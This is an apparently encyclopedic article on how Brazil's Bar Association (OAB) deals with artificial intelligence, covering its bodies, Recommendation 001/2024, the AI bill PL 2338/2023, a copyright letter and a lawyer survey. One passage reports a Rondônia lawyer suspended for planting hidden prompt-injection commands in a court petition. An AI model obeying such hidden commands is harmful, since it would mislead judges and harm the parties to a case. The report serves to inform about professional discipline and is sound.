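# The Brazilian Bar Association (OAB) on Artificial Intelligence: the AI Bill, Legal Practice and the Courts

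## What the OAB is and which of its bodies speak on AI

The Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil (OAB), or Brazilian Bar Association, licenses and disciplines Brazil's lawyers and speaks for them publicly. Nobody may practise law in Brazil without registering with it. Since 2024 it has also taken part in public debate about artificial intelligence. Its national council has issued guidelines on generative AI (systems such as chatbots, which produce text, images or sound from patterns learned in training). Some of its officers have commented on the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. Its São Paulo branch has sued the legal technology company Enter.

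Newspapers tend to call all of these actors "the OAB". In September 2026, *Meta bilionária da Enter esbarra em ofensiva da OAB contra IA jurídica* (Machado da Costa, 2026), published in the magazine *Veja*, described an offensive by the OAB against legal AI. A month later, *A advocacia entre o "Enter" na inovação ou o Delete na IA* (Aragão, 2026), also in *Veja*, discussed the lawsuit as one brought by OAB-SP, the São Paulo branch. The distinction matters because a branch in one state cannot make rules for lawyers in another.

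### A regulator that also represents

The OAB dates from 1930, and its legal basis today is the Statute of Advocacy (Law 8.906 of 4 July 1994). Article 44 requires it to defend the Constitution, human rights and the proper administration of justice. It also makes the OAB solely responsible for representing, defending, selecting and disciplining lawyers throughout Brazil. Under the same article, the OAB has no hierarchical tie to the government.

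The OAB both represents and regulates Brazil's lawyers. Some countries separate these roles; in England and Wales, for example, the Law Society represents solicitors and another authority regulates them. The OAB's dual role makes its motives on AI hard to read. A rule that only lawyers may give legal advice protects clients from case law invented by a chatbot, but it also protects lawyers' income from cheaper competition, and the OAB has reason to want both.

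The Federal Council, in Brasília, is the national governing body. Each of the 26 states and the Federal District sends three councillors, who vote as one delegation. Below the council are 27 state sections (*seccionais*), known by initials such as OAB-SP or OAB-RJ, and below those are many local subsections. Lawyers deal mostly with the state sections, which decide who may register and hear disciplinary cases first.

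A judge can fine a lawyer for misusing AI in a case, but professional discipline is the OAB's responsibility, so courts depend on it to take such cases further. According to *Boletim Cybernews* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm TozziniFreire, the Supreme Court penalised a lawyer in May 2025 over a petition with AI-generated content, then notified the Federal Council and OAB-BA, the Bahia section, so that they could act.

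A section can also act quickly on its own. In June 2026 OAB-RO, the Rondônia section, suspended a lawyer as a precaution after a judge found hidden commands in a petition. Such commands, known as prompt injection, could have influenced any AI system the court used to read it. According to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026), the section relied on an emergency power that the Federal Council recognises for section presidents in exceptionally serious situations. The section's president, Márcio Nogueira, insisted that lawyers' use of AI was not at issue.

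### Reserved activities

Much of the OAB's interest in AI stems from article 1 of the Statute, which reserves two kinds of work for lawyers. The first is acting for someone before the courts, such as by filing a lawsuit, signing a defence or lodging an appeal. The second is legal consultancy, advice and management, including writing an opinion on a contract or running a company's legal department. Anyone may file a habeas corpus petition, however, and people with small claims can go to the small-claims courts without a lawyer. Outside such exceptions, article 4 voids these acts when an unregistered person performs them.

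Congress wrote this in 1994 for people, who are either lawyers or non-lawyers, and the distinction is hard to apply to software. A program looks like a tool when a lawyer reads, corrects and signs the defence it drafts, but a company selling the same draft straight to the public looks much more like unlicensed practice. Most products now on the market fall between these cases. The Federal Council's Recommendation 001/2024 tells lawyers not to delegate any reserved activity to an AI system, but it does not specify how much drafting a machine can do before it counts as delegation.

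### How much each kind of statement weighs

A *provimento* is a rule that binds every lawyer in the country. The Federal Council issues them under Article 54, item V, of the Statute. Provimento 205/2021, for instance, sets the limits on lawyers' advertising.

A recommendation carries less force, even when the full council votes for it. One example is Recommendation 001/2024, which the rapporteur, Caputo Neto (2024), put to the full session in *Proposição n. 49.0000.2024.007325-9/COP*. The session approved it unanimously on 11 November 2024, and the council published it in the OAB's gazette three days later as *Recomendação n. 001/2024* (2024). Its preamble rests on item III of article 54, the council's general duty to watch over the dignity and independence of the profession, not its power to make binding rules.

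The recommendation is not binding, although several items state what lawyers "must" do and one refers to the document as "this Provimento", which is probably a drafting slip. Departing from it does not in itself break a binding rule, but leaking a client's secrets to a chatbot or citing a ruling that does not exist does, because of duties in the Statute, the Code of Ethics and the Code of Civil Procedure. The AI commission of the Rio de Janeiro section takes much the same view in OAB-RJ's *Cartilha para o uso ético da IA na prática jurídica*, which describes the recommendation as old duties applied to a digital setting, not as a "new ethics". A disciplinary panel could still use the recommendation as evidence of what a careful lawyer does, so it would be unwise to ignore it.

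Commissions, a step further down, study a subject and advise, and their opinions commit the OAB only if a council adopts them. Their number is a good reason for caution, since OAB-SP counts more than 4,500 of them across the state section and its subsections, with 55,000 lawyers taking part. A booklet from a state section is educational material and creates no duty, even for lawyers in that state.

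Remarks by the OAB's national president, Beto Simonetti, and by the heads of its state sections carry political weight but no legal force. Nogueira, head of the Rondônia section, argued in Correio Braziliense's *O futuro da Justiça pode ser tecnológico, mas precisa continuar humano* (2026) that AI can make the courts more efficient so long as it does not replace human responsibility. Paulo Siqueira, head of the Federal District section, called for a responsible debate on regulation at a conference in Salvador in November 2026, as reported in Tarde's *"Precisa enfrentar com responsabilidade", diz presidente da OAB-DF sobre regulamentação da IA* (2026). These remarks are compatible with almost any rule, which is another reason not to read them as policy.

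### The bodies that work on AI

The National Observatory on Cybersecurity, Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection has had the most concrete effect so far. The Federal Council's board set it up, and Caputo Neto still described it as newly created in late 2024. Its coordinator at the time, Rodrigo Badaró, submitted the draft of Recommendation 001/2024 in July 2024. Carlos José Santos da Silva, a federal councillor from São Paulo, proposed substantial additions to the draft, which the rapporteur added to the text before the vote.

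The Federal Council also has a Special Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its president in July 2025 was Layla Abdo, a lawyer who specialises in regulation. In Correio Braziliense's *Marco legal da inteligência artificial busca estabelecer regras para a tecnologia* (2025), she praised the AI bill for imposing heavier duties on riskier systems. The article gave her title but mentioned no vote by the commission, so the praise should be read as her own view. A similar group probably existed earlier under another name, since an undated nomination file on gov.br describes the lawyer Coriolano Camargo as a member of the council's "National Commission on Artificial Intelligence".

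These titles need dates because OAB boards serve three-year terms. The current term began in February 2025, so Badaró's post as coordinator belongs to the previous term and Abdo's presidency to the current one. Commission posts are appointments and often go to federal councillors. For example, A Gazeta do Acre's *Acre tem novos integrantes em comissões nacionais do Conselho Federal da OAB* (2022) reports that a councillor from Acre took over the special commission on criminal procedure in 2022.

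AI also concerns two other commissions of the Federal Council, those on digital law and on copyright. It bears on copyright because the AI bill, as the Senate passed it, would require developers to pay authors whose works are used to train their systems.

Among the state sections, OAB-RJ has published the most introductory material. Graziela Bonfim is president of its AI commission and Tayná Carneiro is vice-president. One of the commission's working groups produced the ethics booklet, with Marcos Costa as coordinator and Raquel Simas as rapporteur. The booklet is undated but discusses cases from 2025. It draws on 126 references and is close to a short textbook, with chapters on professional duties and data protection, a checklist and a glossary. The case studies are its best part. One concerns a lawyer in Santa Catarina whose petition cited a bar owner as a judge. Another concerns a judge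 in Maranhão whose output rose from about 80 decisions a month to 969, which led the state's judicial inspectorate to open an inquiry.

The booklet also shows why such material carries little authority. OAB-RJ says the AI bill is in the Senate, but cites a news story from October 2025, ten months after the Senate passed the bill. It also advises lawyers to obtain a client's consent "when necessary", for example before sharing sensitive data. The Federal Council's Recommendation 001/2024 calls for a signed document whenever a lawyer uses AI on a client's case, so a lawyer who followed only the booklet could fall short of that guidance.

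The same commission issued an e-book for older lawyers, *Descomplicando a tecnologia*, by Carla Oliveira and Sharon Castro (2025). It explains how to open accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write a prompt (the instruction a user types), save time with keyboard shortcuts and behave in a video hearing. It tells readers to check everything, since AI has no ethical or legal judgment of its own. It also suggests ChatGPT for meeting summaries and Claude for long documents and contracts. This advice is in some tension with the ethics booklet, which warns that uploading confidential papers to public tools may breach professional secrecy. A further guide, OAB-RJ's *Advocacia 5.0 e a Era da Inteligência Artificial*, is more promotional and describes a coming "synergy" between human and artificial intelligence.

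The OAB's São Paulo section assigns the subject to a commission on privacy, data protection and AI. Pacheco's *Relatório Final do Comitê de Acompanhamento do Programa Sandbox Regulatório da OAB/SP* names the commission's president as Solano de Camargo, who also sat on the managing committee of the section's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial scheme for new services.

### The national plan of June 2026

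The Federal Council's most ambitious project on AI is a national plan for bringing it into the profession, the Plano Nacional de Integração da Inteligência Artificial na Advocacia (PNIAA). Justiça em Foco reported the announcement on 11 June 2026 in *Conselho Federal da OAB anuncia plano nacional para integrar inteligência artificial*. The plan's central element is a survey of lawyers that the OAB ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and IDP, a Brazilian teaching and research institute. Mac Cord (2026), in *OAB e Stanford lançam pesquisa nacional sobre impacto da IA na advocacia*, reported that the findings are to form the basis of national guidelines on the ethical and safe use of AI.

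The OAB and its partners have completed the survey, which went to about 250,000 lawyers and received 18,668 replies (roughly 7.5%). The researchers selected about 2,900 of the respondents, aiming for regional balance. Some joined online sessions where they received information on competing positions and debated proposals with colleagues, while others formed a control group that took no part in the discussions. Lopes (2026), in *Pesquisa com 18 mil advogados revela opiniões sobre uso de IA*, reported the first results from a national forum in Brasília on 24 August. Support for several proposals fell sharply among lawyers who had debated them.

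| Proposal | Support before debate | Support after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with digital platforms must include data-protection and secrecy clauses, with liability for the lawyer | 79.4% | 51.5% |
| The OAB should build a single identity-verification platform against fake profiles and scams | 91.9% | 75.9% |
| Data from court cases must stay on Brazilian territory | 54% | 42.7% |
| Lawyers must tell clients when AI influences filings, strategy or the handling of data in outside systems | 48.7% | 37% |

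The control group's support barely changed on the first two proposals and rose on telling clients about AI. This is decent evidence that the debates, not outside events, changed minds. It is weaker evidence about Brazilian lawyers in general, since so few answered the questionnaire and the outcome of any such exercise depends on the briefing material. The poll also covered only lawyers. Two of the four proposals would place new duties on them, and clients might well have answered differently. As Lopes notes, not every proposal lost support.

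The survey result on disclosure conflicts with the Federal Council's own recommendation, which already asks lawyers to give written notice and get the client's signature. Only 37% of the lawyers who had debated the matter favoured a duty even to inform the client. If the new guidelines follow the survey, they will probably loosen what the council approved in 2024. If they keep the consent rule, the council will have to explain why it set aside the informed view it had sought.

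The guidelines do not seem to have been issued yet. On 25 November 2026, Simonetti still spoke of regulation as yet to come, according to Tarde's *Presidente da OAB prevê regulamentação da IA e uso da ferramenta* (2026).

### The IAB is a different organisation

The Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros (IAB) is a learned society of lawyers founded in 1843, almost ninety years before the OAB. Lawyers join it by choice, and it cannot license or punish anyone. People confuse it with the OAB because the names are alike, the IAB's offices in Rio de Janeiro are on the same avenue as OAB-RJ's, and the Statute makes the IAB an honorary member of the Federal Council, where it can speak but not vote.

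The institute takes positions through its own procedure, without going through the OAB. Its commissions write opinions on bills, and its plenary votes on those opinions, as it did with two of them at the May 2025 session recorded in the IAB's *Ata 3ª Sessão Ordinária* (2025).

The document most likely to be mistaken for an OAB opinion is IAB's *Projeto de Lei nº 2.338/2023*, a long opinion on the version of the AI bill that Senator Eduardo Gomes presented on 4 July 2024. An IAB commission goes through the bill article by article and proposes new wording. The commission wants the law to make clear whether it covers foreign companies that have no office in Brazil, and it asks for specific protection for "hypervulnerable" people, meaning children, the elderly and people with disabilities. The format and tone are what a reader would expect from the OAB, but the document is on the institute's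 letterhead and expresses the institute's view.

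## The OAB in the debate on the AI bill

The IAB examined one of several versions of the AI bill in July 2024. Work on the text began in February 2022, when the president of the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to combine three older bills. The Chamber of Deputies has had the bill since March 2025 and has not voted on it. People who held OAB positions took part at various points, speaking for the Observatory or for a commission. An OAB body made its most detailed demands about copyright, as one of many signatories.

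### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission of jurists. The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, as rapporteur, drew the work together and presented the result. The members heard more than 50 experts, received over 100 written contributions and split into five groups to draft the chapters. They approved the text unanimously on 1 December 2022. According to the minutes (Senado Federal, *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022), Mendes said they had not even imagined that the vote would be unanimous.

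Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill that grew out of this draft on 3 May 2023. In August the Senate created its temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, and Senator Eduardo Gomes became the rapporteur. The committee held ten hearings in just over two weeks that October and November, and four more between July and September 2024. The official log of the bill's passage, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), also records that Gomes presented a report on 7 June 2024 and revised it on at least five later dates. Opinions on the bill from different dates may therefore address different texts.

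Some of the last changes to the bill were political. By December senators had filed almost 200 amendments, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported, and the parties disagreed over passages that would have required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. According to Brasil de Fato, Gomes cut some passages, and the government and opposition then let the bill through committee on 5 December without a recorded vote. The full Senate passed it five days later. Four senators (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta) voted against it, although Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) has called the vote unanimous.

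The Chamber had already passed its own AI bill, PL 21/2020, which mostly set out principles, and now had to review a much more substantial text. Luísa Canziani chairs the special committee on the bill, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is the rapporteur. Under the *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), the committee was to hold hearings, draft a report and then vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, counted 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

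The report has taken far longer. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing the report and because Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Any change the deputies make sends the bill back to the Senate, which has the last word. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 others attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There seems to have been no vote since then.

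### Risk, rights and supervision

The bill sorts AI systems by the danger they pose to people and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. The jurists' draft banned systems in the top category, "excessive risk". This category consisted of subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit weaknesses such as age or disability to the same end, and universal social scoring by the government.

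The next category down, "high risk", was a fixed list of uses that included recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. A supplier would check its system against the list before putting it on the market. If it was listed, the supplier would have to document the system, log its operation automatically, test its reliability, take measures against discriminatory bias and make its results explainable.

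Mendes read out one of the list's entries as "administração da justiça", the administration of justice. In the text it later passed, the Senate narrowed this entry to systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law where individual liberties are at risk, and excluded tools for administrative work. A program that proposes a criminal sentence would be high-risk, while one that sorts incoming petitions by subject probably would not. The entry does not, on its face, cover software lawyers use to draft petitions. Courts also have their own rules in CNJ Resolution 615/2025, which does not depend on the bill.

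Law firms would still have duties. The jurists distinguished the supplier, who develops a system, from the operator, who uses it in their own name or for their own benefit, and exempted only personal, non-professional use. By that definition, a firm that uses a chatbot to prepare clients' cases is an operator.

The draft gave anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, the right to know in advance that they were dealing with one, to ask for an explanation, to contest decisions that significantly affected them and to have a human take part. It also gave them rights to privacy and to protection from discrimination. The Senate kept the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination for all systems but limited explanation, challenge and human review to high-risk ones. This may be the change that practising lawyers notice most, since it affects which complaints a client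 can bring.

The rules on liability changed too. The jurists wanted suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for damage even when they were not at fault. For other systems, they would have presumed fault unless the company disproved it. The Senate's text instead relies on the Consumer Protection Code and the Civil Code, and allows judges to shift the burden of proof when the victim is at a serious disadvantage.

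To enforce all this, the bill would create a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), with the data protection authority, the ANPD, as coordinator. It would regulate high-risk systems and carry out inspections. The executive has proposed a companion bill to set up the same system, as Jornal Empresas & Negócios noted in May 2026, probably because the constitution allows only the president to propose laws that organise the federal administration, and the main AI bill came from a senator.

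### Who spoke for the OAB

The Senate lists Rodrigo Badaró as a hearing speaker under two different posts. On 26 October 2023 he spoke about the main elements of AI regulation as a member of the CNMP, the council that oversees public prosecutors. The OAB nominates two of that council's members, but they do not speak for the OAB. On 2 July 2024 he spoke for an OAB body on the bill itself, and the Senate transcript introduces him as coordinator of the Federal Council's Observatory. The Observatory was also working on Recommendation 001/2024 that month.

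Gomes read out a revised bill two days after that hearing, but the timing alone does not show that the OAB prompted any of the changes. Nine people spoke on 2 July, among them a trade-union lawyer, a director of Reporters Without Borders and the head of a telecommunications association. The committee heard eleven more the next day, when senators also filed 26 amendments.

Whatever posts Mendes has held in the OAB, she worked on the draft for the Senate, and it belongs to the commission that the Senate appointed. The 2022 minutes list her as professor and rapporteur. When the CTIA invited her to discuss the jurists' report on 17 October 2023, she came as a professor at the University of Brasília. Ana Amelia Menna Barreto, who spoke on 25 October 2023, represented the IAB, where she was president of the AI commission.

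The three main interventions by people with OAB titles were Badaró's testimony, a letter in 2024 and an interview in 2025, and none of them was a decision of the Federal Council.

### The copyright letter of April 2024

On 8 April 2024 organisations from music, film and television, publishing, drama and journalism wrote to the senators about the use of their works to train AI. The IAB and the Federal Council's copyright commission joined them. Sydney Sanches, president of both, signed the letter with Paulo Rosa, president of the record-industry association Pro-Música Brasil. The copy on the website of Pro-Música Brasil (2024) names the commission, but the Senate's log lists the first author only as "OAB", so anyone who relied on the log would mistake the commission's view for that of the whole organisation.

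The signatories argue that existing law already requires anyone who uses a protected work to get the owner's permission first. Developers of generative AI use such works on a massive scale without asking, which the signatories consider a violation of copyright that the bill should stop. They also warn that technology giants are taking Brazil's cultural heritage and giving creators nothing in return.

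The first step is the weakest, because the signatories call the need for a prior licence common sense while publishers and developers are still litigating in several countries over whether training a model requires one. The jurists had also leaned towards the opposite view and included a specific right to mine data in their draft. That gave copyright owners good reason to write to the senators, but it also suggests that the law was less settled than they claimed.

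The letter lists six demands, none tied to a numbered article of the bill. The Senate met some of them, at least in part.

| Demand | Text the Senate passed |
|---|---|
| Developers must get authorisation before mining or training on protected works | Not met: owners may forbid the use, but developers need not ask first |
| AI-generated content gets no intellectual-property protection | Apparently left open |
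| Any exceptions must be narrow and never cover commercial training | Largely met: the exception is for bodies such as research institutions, libraries and museums, without commercial aims |
| Training must be transparent, and owners must be able to monitor the use of their works | Partly met: developers must publish a summary of the protected content they used |
| Developers bear strict liability for damage | Not met as a general rule: the existing codes apply |
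| The burden of proof always falls on developers | Not met: a judge may shift it in some cases |

Payment is not among the six, although the signatories list it earlier in the letter as a right that a fair law should secure. They got most of what they wanted on payment, since the Senate's text requires developers to pay the owners of works they use in training. Prior authorisation would be very different, because it would let owners refuse or name a price before training starts. Owners who may only forbid the use must first find out about it, and a published summary may not be detailed enough for that.

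It is impossible to say how much the OAB's commission contributed to the payment rule, because many others were also pressing for it. The letter was a joint one, and in May Sindcine, a film workers' union, sent its own request on behalf of the audiovisual sector. On 3 July the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke at a CTIA hearing, as did representatives of children's authors and of dubbing artists.

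### Abdo's case for the bill and the objections of business

Layla Abdo, president of the Federal Council's AI commission, made a broader case for the Senate's text in July 2025. She told Correio Braziliense that the bill subordinates technological innovation to fundamental rights and democracy. Read strictly, this means a profitable use of AI should not go ahead if it cannot be made compatible with people's rights. In practice, the bill applies the principle much more mildly through its risk tiers, which ban few uses outright and let most others continue under conditions.

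Abdo praises the bill for scaling duties to risk and expects its risk tiers to ease trade with Europe, which already uses the method. This is plausible, because a company can reuse much of its paperwork when two markets classify risk in similar ways, though it would still have to obey both laws, and their lists and deadlines can differ. She is less convincing when she cites the more than 240 amendments as evidence of the senators' effort to build a robust framework. So many amendments could equally reflect disagreement, and one senator withdrew 14 of them before the vote.

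Businesses had plenty of chances to put their case to the CTIA. The hearing of 1 July 2024, recorded in Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), dealt with the risk tiers. The speakers included representatives of the software association ABES, the National Confederation of Industry and the AI association Abria, as well as Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of Talisman IA, the start-up that later became Enter, which OAB-SP has sued. In September the committee held another hearing, this time on self-regulation, under which companies would write and enforce much of their own code of conduct. The National Confederation of Industry took part again, along with a technology industry council from Washington.

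The business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios argued in May 2026 that the Senate's text, if kept as it is, could make the rules less predictable, although the law promises certainty. The high-risk list might have this effect. Mendes defended a closed list because suppliers could check whether their products were on it, but the jurists also wanted an authority to keep it up to date. A product that was not on the list at launch might therefore be added a year later.

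That is a fair worry, but a list that nobody could update would soon miss the most dangerous uses, and a transition period for products already on sale would deal with much of the problem. Delay has not given companies certainty either. Startupi described a regulatory vacuum in which companies already had to adapt to the electoral court's strict demands for the 2026 campaign.

Cost is a more serious objection. Fabiano Carvalho, chief executive of the technology company Ikhon, supports the bill but told Correio Braziliense that systems already in use would need significant changes, with continuous documentation, risk assessments and new means of supervision. A start-up with ten employees cannot spread that expense over millions of customers as a bank can. The tiers spare small companies only if they avoid high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and health, which are obvious markets for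 them. Carvalho answers that investors value legal certainty and that regulation organises development without preventing it. The jurists also provided for regulatory sandboxes, where companies could test products under supervision. Neither legal certainty nor sandboxes would help much if a small company already has a product on the market and has to pay for the changes now. Carvalho also wants lawmakers to align the bill with the data protection law so that authorities do not overlap.

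Some lawyers also argue for waiting. IAB's *Parecer* accepts that Brazil needs an AI law but warns against legislating on something not yet understood, and against blocking innovation with too many rules. In July 2024, Senator Marcos Rogério asked the CTIA to postpone both the debate and the vote, and the committee postponed the bill that month. Four years after the jurists finished their draft, lack of time to study the subject is a weaker reason for delay. But there is now more reason to revise the details, because AI systems can do far more than they could in 2022.

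## The OAB's guidance on generative AI in legal practice

The OAB's Federal Council approved Recommendation 001/2024, for lawyers who use generative AI, a month before the Senate passed the AI bill. Most of it applies duties that lawyers already had, such as keeping clients' secrets and telling judges the truth. The main new rule is that a client must agree in writing before a lawyer uses AI on the case. This rule was a late addition to the text and is the hardest part to follow exactly.

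### How the council wrote it

The Observatory filed its draft on 17 July 2024. The rapporteur, Francisco Caputo Neto, a federal councillor from the Federal District, gave a first vote on 21 October. At the session of 11 November, Carlos José Santos da Silva of the São Paulo delegation presented his additions. Caputo replaced his October vote with one that included them, and the council approved the longer text the same day.

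| Subject | Observatory's draft | Santos da Silva's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Client data | Protect secrecy and vet the supplier | Follow the data protection law before entering confidential data |
| Court filings | Take special care with case law and scholarship found by AI | Review all AI output in full before filing |
| Law firms | Train the team | Partners must set policies, provide training and monitor compliance |
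| Telling the client | Transparency recommended, by contract, notice or other suitable means | Written explanation, signature, right to refuse and a record on file |

The council's reason for wanting a signature is unclear. Caputo Neto calls the additions pertinent and says they complement the draft, but he doesn't argue for the signature requirement in particular. The vote's summary of the chapter on clients mentions transparency and the right to deal with a human being but not consent, probably because he wrote it for the shorter draft.

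Santos da Silva seems to have had a binding rule in mind. Besides "this Provimento", the additions refer to "this article", although the recommendation has no articles, and their wording for the closing item called the whole text "this norm". The Conselho Federal da OAB changed that to "this RECOMMENDATION" in the published version, which is decent evidence that the council knew it was issuing only a recommendation.

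### Client data and the choice of supplier

Under items 2.1 to 2.5, lawyers must protect professional secrecy when they enter information into an AI system, and watch for details that could accidentally identify a client. Deleting the client's name may not be enough. For example, if a petition concerns the only heart surgeon in a small town, anyone who knows the town can identify the client.

Lawyers must also choose the supplier carefully. The supplier should protect the data they enter, take security measures and let them exclude their data from model training. If it shares data, its privacy policy should state why. A large firm can negotiate these points in a contract, but a lawyer working alone can only read the policy, change the settings and trust the supplier on the rest.

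Existing law also leaves it unclear whether stored chatbot conversations are protected. Article 7 of the Statute, as reproduced in Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei 8906* (1994), makes a lawyer's working tools and electronic correspondence inviolable when they relate to legal practice. It does not mention chatbot logs on a foreign company's server, and a lawyer would be unwise to assume that it covers them.

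Under item 2.4, chatbots that talk to clients must identify themselves as machines and may not carry out activities reserved for lawyers. A firm's chatbot can book an appointment or collect documents, but it should not advise a dismissed worker on whether to sue.

### Human judgment and checked citations

Item 3.1 forbids lawyers to leave professional judgment to AI without human supervision, or to delegate any reserved activity to it. Item 4.3.4 lists the drafting of legal documents among the uses that need the client's consent, so the council must have meant to allow AI drafts of court filings, even though acting before the courts is reserved work. Together, the two items seem to let AI write a draft as long as a lawyer decides what to argue and takes responsibility for the result.

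Lawyers must review all AI output in full before filing anything. In item 3.2, the OAB asks for special care with case law and scholarship and cites article 77 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which requires truthfulness in court. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists fabricated citations among the AI problems that Brazilian courts are already handling.

A lawyer can read every page without exercising much judgment. Crespo (2026) argues in *Quem decide quando a IA recomenda?* that safeguards should measure a lawyer's real power to reject the AI's output more than the lawyer's presence. Matheus Puppe, the Federal Council's data protection officer, takes a similar view of human review in general, writing in *Legal Landscapes* that a reviewer needs adequate information, enough time, relevant competence and the authority to reverse the result.

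This matters most in high-volume work. An associate who has to approve 200 AI-drafted defences in a day might manage to read them all, but could not reject many without missing deadlines. The recommendation sets no limit on such work, and item 3.3 condemns "excessive dependence" on AI without defining the term. Item 3.6 makes partners and managers responsible for policies, training and monitoring, so any limit would have to come from them.

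Items 3.4, 3.5 and 3.8 concern competence. Lawyers should understand roughly how their tools work and where they fail, keep their knowledge up to date and consult specialists when necessary.

### The client's signature

Before using AI on a case, the lawyer must give the client a document that explains in clear language the purpose of using AI, its benefits and limits in that case, the risks of error or data exposure, the security measures, and the possibility of human review. The client authorises the use by signing the document.

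If a client refuses, the lawyer must respect that decision and explain what other methods, technological or manual, are available. The recommendation leaves open whether the lawyer may charge more for the slower method or decline the case.

The lawyer must keep the document until the work for the client ends. Keeping it longer would be prudent, because complaints often come after a case is lost, and the Statute gives the OAB five years from the official finding of an infraction to punish it.

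These requirements are hard to reconcile with the Observatory's original wording, which the council kept. Item 4.1 only recommends transparency, and item 4.2 allows lawyers to use a contract, a notice or another suitable means. But item 4.3.4 makes the signed document "obligatory" at any stage of the work, including legal research and document analysis. Lawyers who follow item 4.2 by putting a notice on their website would not meet item 4.3.1, which requires a signature.

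### An appeal drafted with a chatbot

Suppose a client has lost a claim against a health insurer that refused to pay for surgery. The lawyer has fifteen working days to appeal and wants a chatbot to write the first draft.

The lawyer begins with the consent document, which the client signs. It explains that the chatbot will organise the arguments and save time, that the chatbot may invent rulings, that the lawyer will check everything, and what will happen to the medical records. The lawyer then picks a service that does not train on its customers' data, and removes the client's name, identity number and case number from the papers. The diagnosis is harder, because a rare one may identify the client but the appeal may depend on it. The lawyer might describe it in general terms and add the details by hand later.

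The draft comes back with three precedents. The lawyer looks up each one on the court's own website and finds that one does not exist, one reached the opposite conclusion and one supports the argument. The lawyer removes the first two, rewrites the argument, checks the facts against the file and rereads the whole text before signing. If a trainee drafted it, the firm's partners must make sure someone supervised the work.

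The recommendation has rules on disclosure to clients but does not require lawyers to tell the court that they used a chatbot. Its rules on litigation concern accuracy.

### What a breach can lead to

If the lawyer files the appeal with the invented precedent still in it, older rules apply. The Code of Civil Procedure allows a judge to fine a party for bad-faith litigation, normally between 1% and 10% of the value of the case, so the client may have to pay for the lawyer's mistake. The code leaves disciplining the lawyer to the OAB, although judges have sometimes penalised lawyers directly.

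IAB's *Inteligencia Artificial e Advocacia* (2025) quotes a Supreme Court ruling in what appears to be the Bahia case of May 2025. The petition had an office program's watermark on its pages, cited rulings that did not exist and misstated a binding precedent. The judge concluded that the lawyer had possibly used AI and had filed the result without reviewing it, and treated this as procedural bad faith. That finding rested on the false content and the failure to check it, and would have been much the same if a trainee had made up the citations.

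The OAB's penalties depend on what the lawyer did. Article 34 of the Statute makes it an infraction to breach professional secrecy without just cause or to distort a ruling to mislead a judge. Either normally leads to censure. Repeated errors that reveal professional incompetence lead to suspension until the lawyer passes new examinations. Puppe similarly distinguishes failing to verify important content, which may be negligence, from presenting content known to be false, which may be intentional misconduct.

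Clients can also sue, since the Statute makes lawyers liable for harm they cause through intent or fault. Filho (2026) argues in *Inteligência Artificial (IA) na advocacia brasileira* that the rules on lawyers' use of AI are still developing but are already clear enough to create concrete obligations, and that civil law applies fully to claims for compensation over misuse.

Punishing a lawyer for a missing signature is much harder. Article 1 of the OAB's Code of Ethics requires lawyers to comply with the Code, the Statute, its general regulations and the Federal Council's provimentos, but it does not mention recommendations. According to the country guide from Legal 500, a legal directory, Brazilian law imposes no general duty to label every service or internal process that uses AI. The best argument for punishment would rely on article 9 of the Code, which requires lawyers to disclose anything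 that could influence a client's decision to hire them. That might cover a plan to put medical records into a public chatbot, but it would be hard to apply to an AI search for precedents.

### For and against signed consent

The best reason to ask the client is secrecy. The secrets belong to the client, who bears much of the harm if they leak and may not guess that a lawyer intends to send them to a technology company. A signed document also protects the lawyer in a later dispute over what the client knew. Some law firms welcomed the guidance. CESA (2026), an association of Brazilian law firms, reports that a speaker at one meeting praised the recommendation for encouraging and regulating AI instead of opposing it. Attendees were also warned that lawyers need to be open with clients about using AI.

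Item 4.3.4 covers too much. Generative AI is now part of search engines, word processors and legal databases, so a lawyer who follows the rule strictly needs a signature for almost any research. Most would add a standard clause to their contracts, but that would not satisfy the recommendation, because the document has to explain the benefits and limits in the specific case.

The rule is even harder to follow in urgent work. A lawyer seeking the release of someone arrested at midnight may be unable to get a signature, and a frightened client might sign anything. Consent also does not improve the work, since an invented precedent does the same damage whether or not the client agreed to the use of a chatbot.

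A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. Lawyers could ask clients for a signature before confidential information goes to an outside system that may keep it or learn from it, and just tell them about other significant uses. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 takes a similar approach, requiring informed consent before a client's information goes into a tool that learns from what users enter.

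### What lawyers thought after debating it

In the survey by the OAB, Stanford and IDP, support for a duty to inform clients fell by almost 12 percentage points, to 37%, among lawyers who debated it. This suggests that many Brazilian lawyers would resist even that duty.

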